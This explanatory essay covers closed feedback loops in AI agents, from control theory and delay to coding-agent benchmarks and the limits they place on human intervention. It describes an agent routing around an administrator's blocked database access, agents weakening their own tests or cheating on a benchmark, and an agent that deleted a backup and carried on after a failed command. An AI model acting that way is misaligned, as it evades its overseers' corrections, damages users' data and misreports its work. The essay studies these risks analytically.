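# Closed feedback loops in AI agents: how acting on the results of one's own actions raises capability and limits human intervention

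## Open loops, closed loops and the place of the human

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a system near a desired state, such as a car at a set speed. It distinguishes open loops, in which actions are fixed in advance whatever their results, from closed loops, in which the system measures the results of its actions and adjusts later actions accordingly. A boiler on a timer runs in an open loop because it burns for an hour every morning whether the house is cold or warm. A thermostat closes the loop because the heat from the boiler changes the temperature reading that switches it on and off. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener built the field of cybernetics on this idea, treating feedback as the basic mechanism of self-regulating systems (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026, *When control meets large language models*).

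The distinction now matters for artificial intelligence because people use language models in two different ways. Someone may ask a model for a route, a diagnosis or a piece of code, and the answer is advice, which has no effect until a person decides to act on it. The other way is to use the model as part of an AI agent, which consists of the model and its harness, the software that runs the model's actions, returns the results, keeps the record and determines when to stop. The agent's environment is everything it acts on and observes, including files, websites, markets and people. When a coding agent runs a test, the result comes back as an observation, the next edit depends on it, and the cycle can repeat without a person doing anything.

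In a closed feedback loop, a system acts on the results of its own actions. This raises the questions of how much more the system can do and what happens to human intervention, meaning a person blocking, correcting or stopping the agent's actions. According to a common argument about loss of control, closing the loop both raises capability and weakens human intervention. Part of this argument can be derived from the structure of feedback, but the rest depends on particular agents and the people around them, and can be settled only by examining cases.

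### The agent loop in symbols

Write h(t) for the history at step t: the task, plus every action and observation so far. The agent's policy, π, gives a probability for each possible next action in the light of that history. At each step the agent draws an action a(t), the environment returns an observation o(t), and both join the history:

a(t) ~ π( · | h(t))

o(t) ~ P( · | h(t), a(t))

h(t+1) = (h(t), a(t), o(t))

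The sign ~ stands for a random draw, and P describes how the environment responds, given the history and the agent's latest action. The loop is closed because a(t) depends on h(t), h(t) contains o(t−1), and o(t−1) depends on a(t−1). An open-loop plan is the special case in which someone writes down every action before the first one runs. The observations may still occur, but no action depends on them.

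A model rarely sees the whole history when it chooses its next action. It sees only the text in its context, and the harness determines what that includes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, conclude that the model alone is open-loop and that the harness closes the loop, so they call only the harness the "controller". In the ordinary sense, a controller is whatever turns observations into actions, which in an AI agent is the model and the harness together.

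FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, defines feedback in its most general form as two systems each influencing the other. The loop is closed when the systems form a cycle and open when something breaks that cycle. The cycle can break in more than one place. If a system only gives advice, the break is between its output and any effect, because a person has to act on the advice. The break comes after the effect when a program sends a thousand emails but never receives the replies.

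### Three things called feedback

Writers on AI use the word "feedback" for three processes that have little to do with one another.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. This allows a model to write out a calculation, identify a mistake in it and redo it. The model's output returns as input, but nothing outside the model has responded. If the model is wrong about what a file contains, rereading its own description of the file gives it no new information about the contents.

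The effects of actions can also return from the environment. When an agent opens a file, for example, the contents enter its context and may contradict what the model has just written. For closed loops in agents, a feedback path is any route by which the effects of an action reach the agent's later decisions, whether or not anybody designed it.

Training on outcomes is a third process, in which developers run a model on many tasks, score the results and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text. Nosrati and colleagues describe one such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a control loop in which the model is the system under control, people's judgements of its answers are the signal, and the learning algorithm is the controller. That loop changes the model, whereas an agent working in a closed loop normally keeps the same weights throughout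 a task, even one that lasts hours, and holds what it has found out in its context. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), which examines how agents divide control between a model and the software around it, also separates training from operation. The run-time cycle of action and observation can have the same structure whether developers trained the model on predicting text, on the results of interaction or on a mixture. A model trained on outcomes may therefore be used only to give advice.

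Writers disagree about whether a closed loop requires more than the return of an action's effects. Worley (2024), in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, defined a closed-loop system as one whose outputs come back in as inputs, and used the definition to argue for limits on such systems. In a comment under the post, Jordan Reynolds objected that this definition is too broad, arguing that a closed loop must return an evaluation of how well the output served a defined objective. By that standard, a language model that only takes its own output back into its context is autoregressive, meaning that it continues its own text, but is not necessarily a closed loop.

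The textbooks mostly favour the wider definition. FBSwiki's definition requires only a cycle. *Introduction*, a chapter from a LibreTexts engineering textbook, mentions an objective, but only in defining a control system, which holds an output to a fixed value or to a set relationship with an input. Such a system is closed-loop if it uses measurements of the output itself. Reynolds's condition fits control better than feedback. The wider term is also useful in practice, since it covers loops that do harm precisely because nothing in them measures anything against a goal. For example, a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker will howl, and no part of that circuit has a target.

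Reynolds makes a valid point about the model that rereads its own text, but the stronger reason to set that case aside is that the environment plays no part in it. The disagreement matters little for most agents, because their context holds both the task and the latest observation, their next action depends on both, and a failed test is an evaluation under any definition. It matters more for unplanned feedback paths, such as an agent's published text later appearing in its own search results.

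### What feedback does to a disturbance

Cruise control is the usual teaching example. In a University of Illinois lecture on control, the open-loop version computes in advance the throttle angle that should give the desired speed. This is difficult because the number of passengers, the hills and the wind vary, and nobody has an exact model of the engine and tyres. The closed-loop version described in *Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) measures the speed and adjusts the throttle to compensate for changes in the road.

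Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that a car, once it has settled, travels at

speed = 2 × throttle − drag

in kilometres per hour, with the drag counted from zero on a flat road. The target is 100, so a throttle of 50 is right. A hill then adds a drag of 20. With the throttle fixed at 50, the speed falls to 80, and the hill has cost the full 20 km/h.

Now let the throttle depend on the error, the target minus the measured speed:

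throttle = 50 + 4.5 × error

The number 4.5 is the gain, which measures how strongly a controller responds to a given error. Putting this throttle into the equation for speed gives speed = 100 + 9 × error − drag. Since the error is 100 minus the speed, error = drag − 9 × error, so error = drag / 10. The hill now slows the car by 2 km/h, and the car climbs at 98 km/h with the throttle at 59. The controller does this without any information about hills.

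This rule will not remove the last 2 km/h of error. If the error were zero, the throttle would return to 50 and the hill would slow the car again. Engineers commonly add integral action, a term that accumulates past errors. FBSwiki notes that this brings the error to zero once the system has settled.

Suppose next that the road is flat and that a person wants the car to go 20 km/h slower. The person ties a rope to the back and pulls hard enough to add a drag of 20. The equations are the same whatever the source of the drag. The throttle goes to 59 and the car slows to 98, a tenth of the reduction the same pull would produce with a fixed throttle. Slowing the car to 80 by pulling would take a drag of 200, ten times what a fixed throttle would require. With integral action, the pull would eventually have no effect on the speed.

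Two other courses are open. The person can change the target, or switch the controller off and leave the throttle where it was.

| Situation | Throttle | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat road, target 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Drag of 20 from a hill, throttle fixed | 50 | 80 |
| Drag of 20 from a hill, controller on | 59 | 98 |
| Drag of 20 from a person, controller on | 59 | 98 |
| Target changed to 80, no drag, controller on | 41 | 82 |
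| Drag of 20 from a person, controller switched off | 50 | 80 |

Setting the target to 80 gives 82 because the rule still starts from a throttle of 50. Lowering the starting throttle to 40 as well gives exactly 80.

The controller's resistance arises from arithmetic, without anything like an intention. It is also limited. If the throttle cannot go beyond 100, a drag of 120 slows the car to 80, because the controller has no more throttle to add. Reynolds points out that engineers have long relied on such limits, and that since the mid-1990s industrial plants have run closed-loop controllers containing neural networks within fixed bounds on how fast, how far and in which direction a setting may move.

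### What delay does

The equations for the car give the speed at which it settles, assuming that it does. If the controller set the throttle once per step and the car reached its full new speed before the next step, each error on a flat road would be −9 times the one before, so an error of 1 would become −9 and then 81. This doesn't happen in a real car because its mass lets the speed change only slightly between corrections.

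A simpler rule isolates the matter. At each step the controller removes a fraction g of the error:

error(t+1) = error(t) − g × error(t)

Each error is the previous one multiplied by 1 − g, so the errors shrink toward zero whenever g is between 0 and 2. At g = 1, a single correction removes the error. At g = 1.5, the controller overcorrects, but the error halves in size each time: 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25.

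Now let the controller receive the error one step late:

error(t+1) = error(t) − g × error(t−1)

With the same g of 1.5, and an error that has stood at 10 for two steps, the sequence runs 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.25, and the swings keep growing. This happens because each correction is based on the error one step earlier, which has since changed. The limit on g comes from solutions in which the error is multiplied by a fixed number z at every step, which requires z² − z + g = 0. The product of the two roots is g. When g is above a quarter, the roots are a complex pair, each of size √g, so the swings shrink only if g is below 1. (For a smaller positive g, both roots are between 0 and 1, and the error fades without swinging.) One step of delay therefore halves the range of g for which the error dies out.

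Longer delays lower the ceiling further. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) gives the ceiling for a delay of τ steps as 2 × sin(π / (4τ + 2)), which is 2 with no delay, 1 at one step, about 0.62 at two and about 0.285 at five.

Itkin also put language models inside such a loop. Small groups of agents estimated the answers to eight numerical questions, while outside code calculated a correction from either the current estimate or one five steps old and passed it to them. The gain was 0.5, which is below the ceiling without the delay and above it with the delay. Without the delay, no runs swung past the true value on both sides in five of the six models tested, and 4 per cent did in the sixth. With the delay, 58 to 100 per cent of each model's runs did. Because the prompt told the agents to follow the correction, this shows only that language models will pass along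 a delayed signal, including its swings. It does not show whether ordinary fact-checking among agents follows a similar rule. Itkin's larger study with 400 factual questions could not settle this, because the agents declined to answer so often that it was unclear whether delay increased or decreased the variability of their errors.

Delay also occurs within a single agent. Zhang and colleagues define "control lag" as the number of steps between when the harness detects an anomaly, such as a failed tool or an empty result, and when a corrective signal reaches the model. Until the signal arrives, the agent keeps building on a faulty state.

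### Why the best policy is never worse than the best plan

Feedback can make errors grow. The case that closing the loop is still an advantage rests on a short proof.

Let J be the expected score on some task, and let a\*(1), …, a\*(T) be the fixed plan with the highest J. Define a policy that takes action a\*(t) at step t whatever the history contains. It takes the same actions as the plan and the environment responds in the same way, so its expected score is the same. It also counts as a closed-loop policy, because it receives observations even though it ignores them. The best closed-loop policy therefore scores at least as well as the best plan.

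A closed loop does better than an open one only if some observation would change the best action. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in either of two files, a test shows which one, and there is time for one edit afterwards. Any fixed plan edits the right file half the time, while a policy that uses the test result does so every time. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) gives an upper limit, under fairly weak assumptions, on how much feedback can improve on the best open-loop strategy. The limit never falls as the mutual information between the controller's actions and the course of the system rises, where mutual information measures how much one reveals about the other. If the actions carry no information about the state of the environment, feedback can help little.

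A good controller will sometimes act to find something out. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) showed in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* that optimal control of an uncertain system includes such probing, and that a designer can weigh an experiment's benefits against its drawbacks. For an agent, running a command just to see what happens can therefore be part of good control, though the command may have other effects.

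The theorem compares the best policy with the best plan, so it does not guarantee that an actual agent, whose policy comes from its training and harness, will do better with feedback. The agent may misread an observation or overreact to it. The controller with a gain of 1.5 and a late signal does worse than no controller, since the error would have stayed at 10 without correction. An agent may also act on false information that someone has planted in a web page, a risk that a fixed plan does not have.

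The proof also assumes that observing takes no time or resources. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control* considers the case where it does, so that an agent can sometimes do better by taking several actions without observing, and describes a method for learning when to do so. This case applies to agents built on language models, because every observation takes time and fills part of the context. J is also only a score, and where it differs from what people want, a policy that raises it more effectively may serve them worse.

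### Four ways the loop can limit human intervention

Closing the loop can help the people in charge as well as hinder them. A machine that follows a fixed plan cannot respond to a warning, so a person who wants to stop it has to cut the power. An agent that receives messages can receive a correction and may act on it. The structure of the loop can still limit human intervention in four ways, which do not always occur together.

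When an AI system only gives advice, nothing happens until a person acts on it. In a closed loop without that step, the system's action takes effect unless somebody prevents it, so it goes ahead if nobody is paying attention. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* calls systems that plan, forecast or check while people keep the power to act "bounded services". The weaknesses it lists for them include persuasion, poorly calibrated advice and overreliance. A person who carries out every recommendation without considering it becomes part of the loop and adds little more than delay.

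Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people may keep control of fast machines in theory but lose it in practice, because their criticism arrives when it no longer matters. "Human action is a feedback action", Wiener wrote, meaning that a person who supervises a machine is also a controller and depends on observations. Wiener compared a supervisor without those observations to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their muscles. Similarly, a working off switch is of little use to someone who lacks the information to decide when to press it. When a machine handles data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

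A rule of thumb puts this into numbers:

actions taken before a response = action rate × human delay

The delay before a person intervenes starts with the first action that somebody would have wanted to stop, and includes the time to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and reach the controls. If an agent acts every five seconds and its owner checks on it after ten minutes, it has already taken 120 actions. Twenty such agents would have taken 2,400. A trading program that sends a thousand orders a second sends 3,000 in the three seconds a very alert supervisor takes to react.

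The rule multiplies two factors, and either can be the large one, so high speed is not essential. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt by learning six months too late that production should have stopped. The rule counts actions without measuring their consequences, so 120 file reads that may be harmless count for more than one deletion that may be irreversible. If the harness holds every action until a person approves it, no action takes effect before the response, but the agent spends much of its time waiting.

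Slow supervision of a fast process can work, and control theory helps explain when. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) analyses systems in which a language model adjusts the settings of a conventional controller every few seconds or minutes, while the controller acts within milliseconds. If the fast loop stays stable under disturbances and the model's errors are bounded, the whole system stays within a bounded distance of its goal. That bound grows with the interval between the model's interventions. A person who checks on an agent occupies a similar position one level up. This is only an analogy, since nobody has established the stability condition for agents in general, but it suggests that occasional oversight is most useful when the agent would stay near its course without help. Forceful late corrections are risky, as the delay example shows, because they may suit a situation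 that has already passed.

The loop also makes later actions hard to review in advance. A careful reader can check a fixed plan of ten actions before anything runs. Under a closed-loop policy, the fifth action depends on four observations that do not yet exist. If each action can return any of ten observations, a complete account of what the agent would do over ten steps has 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 entries, too many for anyone to approve one by one. People can instead approve the goal and set general limits, or judge each action when it comes due, which restores the human step and its delay. An agent can write out a plan for approval, which may be useful, but the plan describes what the agent will do only as long as the results are as expected.

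A controller that keeps a vehicle on course over hills also resists a person pulling the vehicle with a rope, provided that the pull reaches it as a disturbance. An agent can respond to a blocked action in the same way. Suppose an administrator removes an agent's access to a database to stop a piece of work. The agent receives an error message much like one a crashed server might produce, and looking for another way to the data is what makes an agent useful when a server crashes. The administrator could avoid this compensation by changing the agent's instructions, which changes its target, or by stopping the harness, which switches the controller off. Whether an agent works around a block depends on whether the observation identifies the block as a person's decision, and on whether the agent's training and instructions make such a decision a reason to stop.

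## Coding agents that run their own code and read the result

Software repair is well suited to measuring what a closed loop adds. The agent can run a test and see the result within seconds or minutes, and a second set of tests, hidden from the agent, can grade its work. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real bug reports in open-source software. The agent receives a report and the faulty code, then writes a patch. The hidden tests check whether the patch fixes the bug without breaking anything else.

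### One bug and two patches

Django, a framework for building websites in Python, lets a programmer combine search conditions with XOR, which should hold when an odd number of the conditions are true. For databases without XOR, Django used a substitute that held only when exactly one condition was true, so it wrongly excluded records that met three. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) records how an agent built on Qwen-3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, repaired this bug.

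Most coding agents use much the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command. If it requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.

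The agent's first patch for Django took the right approach, checking whether the number of true conditions was odd, but it rebuilt the search expression with the connector still set to XOR. When Django tried to translate that expression for the database, the XOR triggered the substitute code, which returned another XOR. The harness applied the patch to a clean copy of Django, ran a test and returned the output, which included the line "Previous line repeated 959 more times" and an error about recursion depth. The agent traced the repetition to the connector and changed XOR to AND. The same test then passed, and the harness submitted the patch. The revision took 23 turns.

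A chatbot that suggests a patch only once would have stopped at the first version, which failed the hidden test for the bug and six hidden tests of behaviour that had worked before. A user who installed it would have been worse off than with no patch. The second version passed all seven tests. The user could have run the first patch, seen the error and pasted it into the chat, giving the model the same observation. The user would then have been closing the loop, at human speed, and could have decided to stop. Tao and colleagues chose this example because the feedback worked, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

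In Codex, the cycle ends when the model replies with a message instead of a command, which may be after hundreds of commands. Unless the harness pauses for permission, the user doesn't have to do anything until then. In *ExecCritic*, the harness submits the patch as soon as the test passes, or after five revisions if it never does. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* places stopping rules, retries and the definition of success in the software around the model. That describes *ExecCritic* well, but in Codex the model's own output ends the work, so the amount of checking depends largely on the model.

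### Where the gain comes from

Observing results lets an agent correct errors. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, and any uncorrected failure ruins the task. Without checks, the task succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. If the agent detects every failure and retries once, each step succeeds 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 99 per cent of the time, and the task succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If it detects only half of the failures, each step succeeds 94.5 per cent of the time, and the task 57 per cent.

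A check can also reject good work. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, d the share of failures that the check detects, and f the share of successes that it wrongly rejects. With one retry after each rejection, a step ends correctly with probability

p(1 − f) + p × f × p + (1 − p) × d × p = p + p(1 − p)(d − f)

The left side adds up the successes that the check accepts, the successes that it rejects but the agent repeats correctly, and the failures that the agent detects and repairs. The retry therefore helps only if d is greater than f. A check that rejects good and bad work equally often adds work without raising the success rate. A check that detects half of the failures but rejects 80 per cent of the successes lowers the ten-step success rate from 35 to 26 per cent.

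This calculation assumes that the agent can undo a failed step and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Real tasks often break these assumptions. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 and Claude models. In one failure they describe, an agent deleted a database backup before it had finished copying the data, which no retry can repair. In another, a shell command failed for lack of permission, and the agent carried on as though it had worked. As tasks grew longer, poor plans and forgotten constraints accounted for more of the failures. Checking each step may miss these problems, because every command can succeed even when the plan is wrong.

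Feedback also lets an agent choose what to observe next. Suppose the last of a program's 1,024 versions is faulty, and a programmer wants to know which version introduced the fault. Every version from that one onward fails a test that the earlier versions pass. Testing version 512 shows which half contains the first faulty version, each later test halves the remaining candidates, and ten tests are enough because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A programmer who had to choose all the tests in advance would need 1,023, because only a test of version 700, for example, can distinguish a fault that began in version 700 from one that began in 701, and the same holds for every other neighbouring pair.

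The shorter search uses fewer tests but does not always take less time, since someone with 1,023 computers could run the fixed set all at once. It is also more vulnerable to wrong results. If each test gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, all ten are right only 60 per cent of the time, and one wrong answer sends every later test to the wrong half. In the full set of 1,023 results, a single wrong answer would usually stand out from its neighbours.

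Coding agents seem to use test files to gather information. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined the test files that five models wrote while repairing bugs. The files contained more statements that printed values from the running program than statements that checked a condition.

A third gain comes from testing several candidates with a checker. If one attempt in ten is right and the checker is always correct, twenty independent attempts will include a right one 88 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88. The agent needs feedback here only to recognise success, but it may do better by using each failure to improve the next candidate. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the harness adds each candidate and the checker's result to the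 context. The model's weights stay fixed, so feedback changes the model's input but not how the model processes it.

Redko and colleagues tested how well models search under these conditions by giving three of them 50 trials each to find the lowest point of an unknown function. The models beat CMA-ES, a standard optimisation algorithm that adjusts its search after every batch of results, on an average of 82 of 100 functions with many low points. They beat it on only 40 of 100 problems based on physical systems, where good solutions were isolated, and 13 of 48 problems in five dimensions. The models tended to stay near the best point they had found, even when the prompt told them to search more broadly. Testing guesses against a checker therefore works best when the model's first guesses are already in the right area, as they often are in ordinary programming.

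### Better harnesses around the same model

Several groups have kept the model fixed and changed the harness, the software around it. Zhang and colleagues, who treat the harness as the controller and the model alone as open-loop, collected such results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4 per cent in Anthropic's own Claude Code. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work on the command line, GPT-5.4 went from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent after an automated process revised its harness.

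These figures compare one harness with another, not feedback with no feedback, since the agent ran commands and acted on the output even under the weaker harness. The same is true of Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, which tested three models in three harnesses on 100 bugs. They call the simplest harness "open-loop", but it gave the model tools and up to 50 steps, so the loop was closed in the ordinary sense. The fullest harness, which added context management, retries, self-checks and a way of returning to earlier states, scored 8.5 to 13 points higher. Changing the model within one harness moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points, partly because the experiment used models that were already close together on a public ranking.

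Zhang and colleagues explain such differences with three quantities from control theory. An agent is stable if its expected distance from the goal never increases from one step to the next:

E[V(s(t+1)) | s(t)] ≤ V(s(t))

Here s(t) is the agent's state, including its context, and V measures how far that state is from states consistent with the goal. Context drift is how far the context's content has moved from where it began, defined as a statistical divergence between numerical representations of the text. Control lag is the earlier example of delay within a single agent.

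These definitions are easier to apply to a car than to a bug fix, because nobody has a general way to measure the distance between a half-finished patch and a correct one. A programmer may also have good reason to increase that distance for a while, such as breaking something on purpose to locate a fault. Drift has a similar weakness, because the context moves away from its starting point both when the agent loses track of the task and when it learns something new. Zhang and colleagues propose more practical substitutes, such as how often an agent resumes progress within a given number of steps after an error. They did not estimate any of these in their experiment, so the control-theory account remains a proposed explanation for the difference in scores.

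### The same model with and without running code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the value of feedback in *To Run or Not to Run*. They gave three coding agents the same 200 bugs, 100 each from the SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified benchmarks. In one condition, the agents could run code freely. In another, the prompt told them not to run tests or project scripts, and the software each project needed was missing. The table shows the percentage of bugs each agent fixed.

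| Agent and model | Bugs from | Running code prohibited | Running code allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13 | 14 |

For the two commercial agents, the average advantage from running code was 1.25 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Across all three agents, running code turned 29 failures into successes and 24 successes into failures. Without running code, Claude Code used 56 to 62 per cent fewer tokens and took about half the time.

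Claude Code sometimes broke the prohibition, but it obtained a usable test result only about 0.4 times per bug, compared with about five times when it could run code freely. When Lin and colleagues blocked the commands instead of just prohibiting them, it fixed 63 of the 100 Verified bugs, four fewer than when it could run code freely. The samples were small, so running code may still have a real benefit of a few points. A formal test could rule out a difference of more than five points in only one of the six comparisons.

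The agents in the restricted condition still worked in a closed loop, since they could search the project, open files and edit them, and what they read affected what they did next. The experiment removed only one type of observation, the result of running the code, so it does not show that a model would do as well writing a patch from the bug report alone.

Agents could often fix these bugs just by reading the code. When the commercial agents succeeded, they edited at least one of the right files more than 95 per cent of the time, with or without running code, and more than half of all their attempts made only one edit. The weakest agent did best when it was allowed one test run, fixing 14 and 17 per cent of the bugs in the two sets. With unlimited runs, test output filled its relatively small context, and it produced a patch for the Lite bugs only half the time.

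Chen and colleagues found a similar result using a different method. They changed the prompt for four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files, and ran each model on 500 bugs. The number of bugs fixed changed by 0 to 13, which was again not statistically significant. This evidence is weaker because the models followed the new instruction on only 37 to 93 per cent of tasks and could still use existing tests. A comparison between models supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4 per cent of the bugs and fixed 71.8 per cent, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6 per cent and fixed 63.4 per cent.

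Elsewhere, feedback makes a large difference. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ABAP, the language of SAP's business software, of which little code is public. No model solved more than 24.1 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt. After up to five rounds of error messages and test results, GPT-5 had solved 77.1 per cent. The same tests supplied the feedback and graded the answers, so the models could revise their code against the final grader, an advantage that an agent repairing a real program lacks. Feedback also helps very small models. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) tested models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on short Python problems and found that revising in response to execution results clearly beat a single attempt. The revisions mostly fixed crashes, and the harness had to stop early to keep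 later revisions from breaking working code.

Feedback can help less in a programming language that a model knows poorly. Redko and colleagues asked models to speed up programs for graphics processors. In CUDA, a widely used language, the share of programs that compiled and gave correct results generally rose with each round of feedback, but in TVM IR, a much rarer language, it fell. The starting programs in TVM IR were already correct, so each attempt to make them faster could break them, which may explain part of the decline. A model can act on a compiler error in ABAP or TVM IR only if it knows the language well enough.

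### How good the test has to be

The agents tested by Lin and colleagues mostly wrote their own tests or chose which existing ones to run. Tao and colleagues instead varied the source of the tests. One agent wrote a test from the bug report without seeing any patch. A second agent repaired the code and received the test's results, but could not read or change the test. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed for each source of tests, the last being SWE-bench's own tests for the bug.

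| Repairing model | Benchmark | No added test | Test by Qwen | Test by GPT-5.6 | SWE-bench's own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Verified | 81.5 | – | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | Pro | 61.6 | – | 62.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | Verified | 61.2 | 57.3 | 65.3 | 69.4 |

The agents in the first column could already run their own checks, so the other columns show the combined effect of adding a fixed, independent test and the extra computing needed to write and use it. This procedure helped or hurt the Qwen repair agent depending on which model wrote the test. Only 22 per cent of Qwen's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct repair, compared with 88 per cent of GPT-5.6's. The retry formula predicts roughly this result, but a bad test can do more damage than the formula allows, because it also steers the next attempt toward the wrong behaviour.

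The results for GPT-5.6 on SWE-bench Pro help interpret the small effects in the earlier experiments. The benchmark's own tests raised the model's score by almost 12 points, so a strong model could make good use of better observations, but the tests the model wrote itself produced almost none of that gain. Tao and colleagues suggest that a Pro bug typically involves more separate behaviours than one generated test covers. This fits the numbers, but they did not isolate it from other differences between the benchmarks.

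An agent can learn more from its tests if it reasons about the code before running them. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) used the same model, MiniMax-M3, throughout and added explicit reasoning about the code to successive stages of the work. All versions could write and run tests. The score on a sample of SWE-bench Pro rose from 53 to 68 per cent, and the largest gain, from 61 to 68, came when the model worked out the inputs and expected outputs before writing its tests.

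An agent also needs to be told what counts as a fault. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 2.9 per cent of bugs when it had to find them itself and 75.3 per cent when it had the original bug reports. When it was told which lines to change but did not have the report, it fixed only 19.2 per cent. Many bugs do not crash the program but make it do something its users did not want. In control terms, the report supplies the target, and without it the agent has no error to correct, however often it runs the program.

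### Passing the test without fixing the bug

A closed loop improves whatever its checker measures. Suppose 20 of every 100 candidate patches are right, and a test passes all of these but also passes 20 of the 80 wrong ones. An agent that tries new candidates until one passes will almost always end with a passing patch, but that patch will be right only half the time. This is much better than the 20 per cent it would get without a test, but far below its pass rate. Allowing more attempts cannot raise the share of right patches above half, because the agent stops at the first pass.

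Lin and colleagues measured how often an agent's own tests pass on a bug it has failed to fix. They looked at bugs that an agent failed to fix whether or not it could run code, and on which it had tested its patch when it could. Claude Code's tests had passed at least once on 65 of 80 such bugs, or 81 per cent, and Codex's on all 52. The weaker OpenCode had a passing test on only 11 per cent of the unfixed bugs where it had run one. The pass rate of individual test runs was also a poor guide to whether a bug was fixed. For Codex, 52 per cent of the runs after the first edit passed on bugs that it fixed, and 56 per cent on bugs that it did not.

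These passes are evidence of weak tests, not of an intention to cheat. An agent that overlooks a case when writing a patch is likely to overlook it again when writing the test. In another Django bug that Tao and colleagues describe, the first patch checked a value's type only if the value was non-empty, so it did not check an empty list. A test by the same agent might well have used a non-empty list and passed. The separately written test used an empty list and failed, which led to the repair.

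An agent that can edit its tests can weaken them until its patch passes, instead of fixing the bug. Tao and colleagues prevented this by locking the test before the repair began. In training, a patch that altered the tests earned no reward, one that passed the selected test but failed the full set earned 0.2, and one that passed both after revision earned 1.0. Once trained this way, the two Qwen agents together fixed 72.6 per cent of the Verified bugs. Agents sometimes cheat, as OpenAI's did on the ExploitGym benchmark, but Lin and colleagues' results show that a loop can produce false successes without any cheating.

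Weak tests also affect human intervention, because the person reviewing a patch often sees the same evidence as the agent. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, Claude Code took 17 to 21 minutes per bug on average when it could run code freely. A user who waits for the closing message takes no part in the work during that time, and may then read that the tests pass. For every bug that Codex tested but could not fix, the tests had passed at some point. The reviewer can get better information by running tests that the agent neither wrote nor chose, but somebody has to write them, which takes up some of the time the agent saved.

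## Agents that read the record of their own actions

A coding agent's context contains test results alongside the agent's own commands, notes and guesses about the cause of a bug. The model may read a guess again ten steps later and treat it as evidence about the program, although rereading a guess does not make it more likely to be true.

### The prize-or-frog game

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrated this mistake with a small game. One box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns to imitate the expert from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

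Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the player opens. Anyone who watches the expert open box 1 can work out where the prize is from Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how well it predicts what happened:

P(θ=1 | a=1) = P(a=1 | θ=1) × P(θ=1) / [P(a=1 | θ=1) × P(θ=1) + P(a=1 | θ=2) × P(θ=2)]

= (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Now the model plays alone. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks at random, say box 1. If it enters its own choice into the same formula, it again gets a probability of 1 for a prize. It would get the same result for box 2, but half the time the box it opens will contain a frog.

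The formula works for the expert because the expert's knowledge links the choice to the prize, whereas nothing links the model's choice to the prize. Statisticians call an action that cuts such a link a causal intervention, written do(a), which is unrelated to human intervention. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who sees that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the time of year, but not someone who decides to run it for ten minutes, because the season did not influence that decision.

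A player who doesn't know where the prize is picks box 1 with the same probability, q, wherever the prize is. With q in place of the expert's probabilities, the calculation becomes

P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

The q cancels, and the model stays uncertain until it sees what is in the box.

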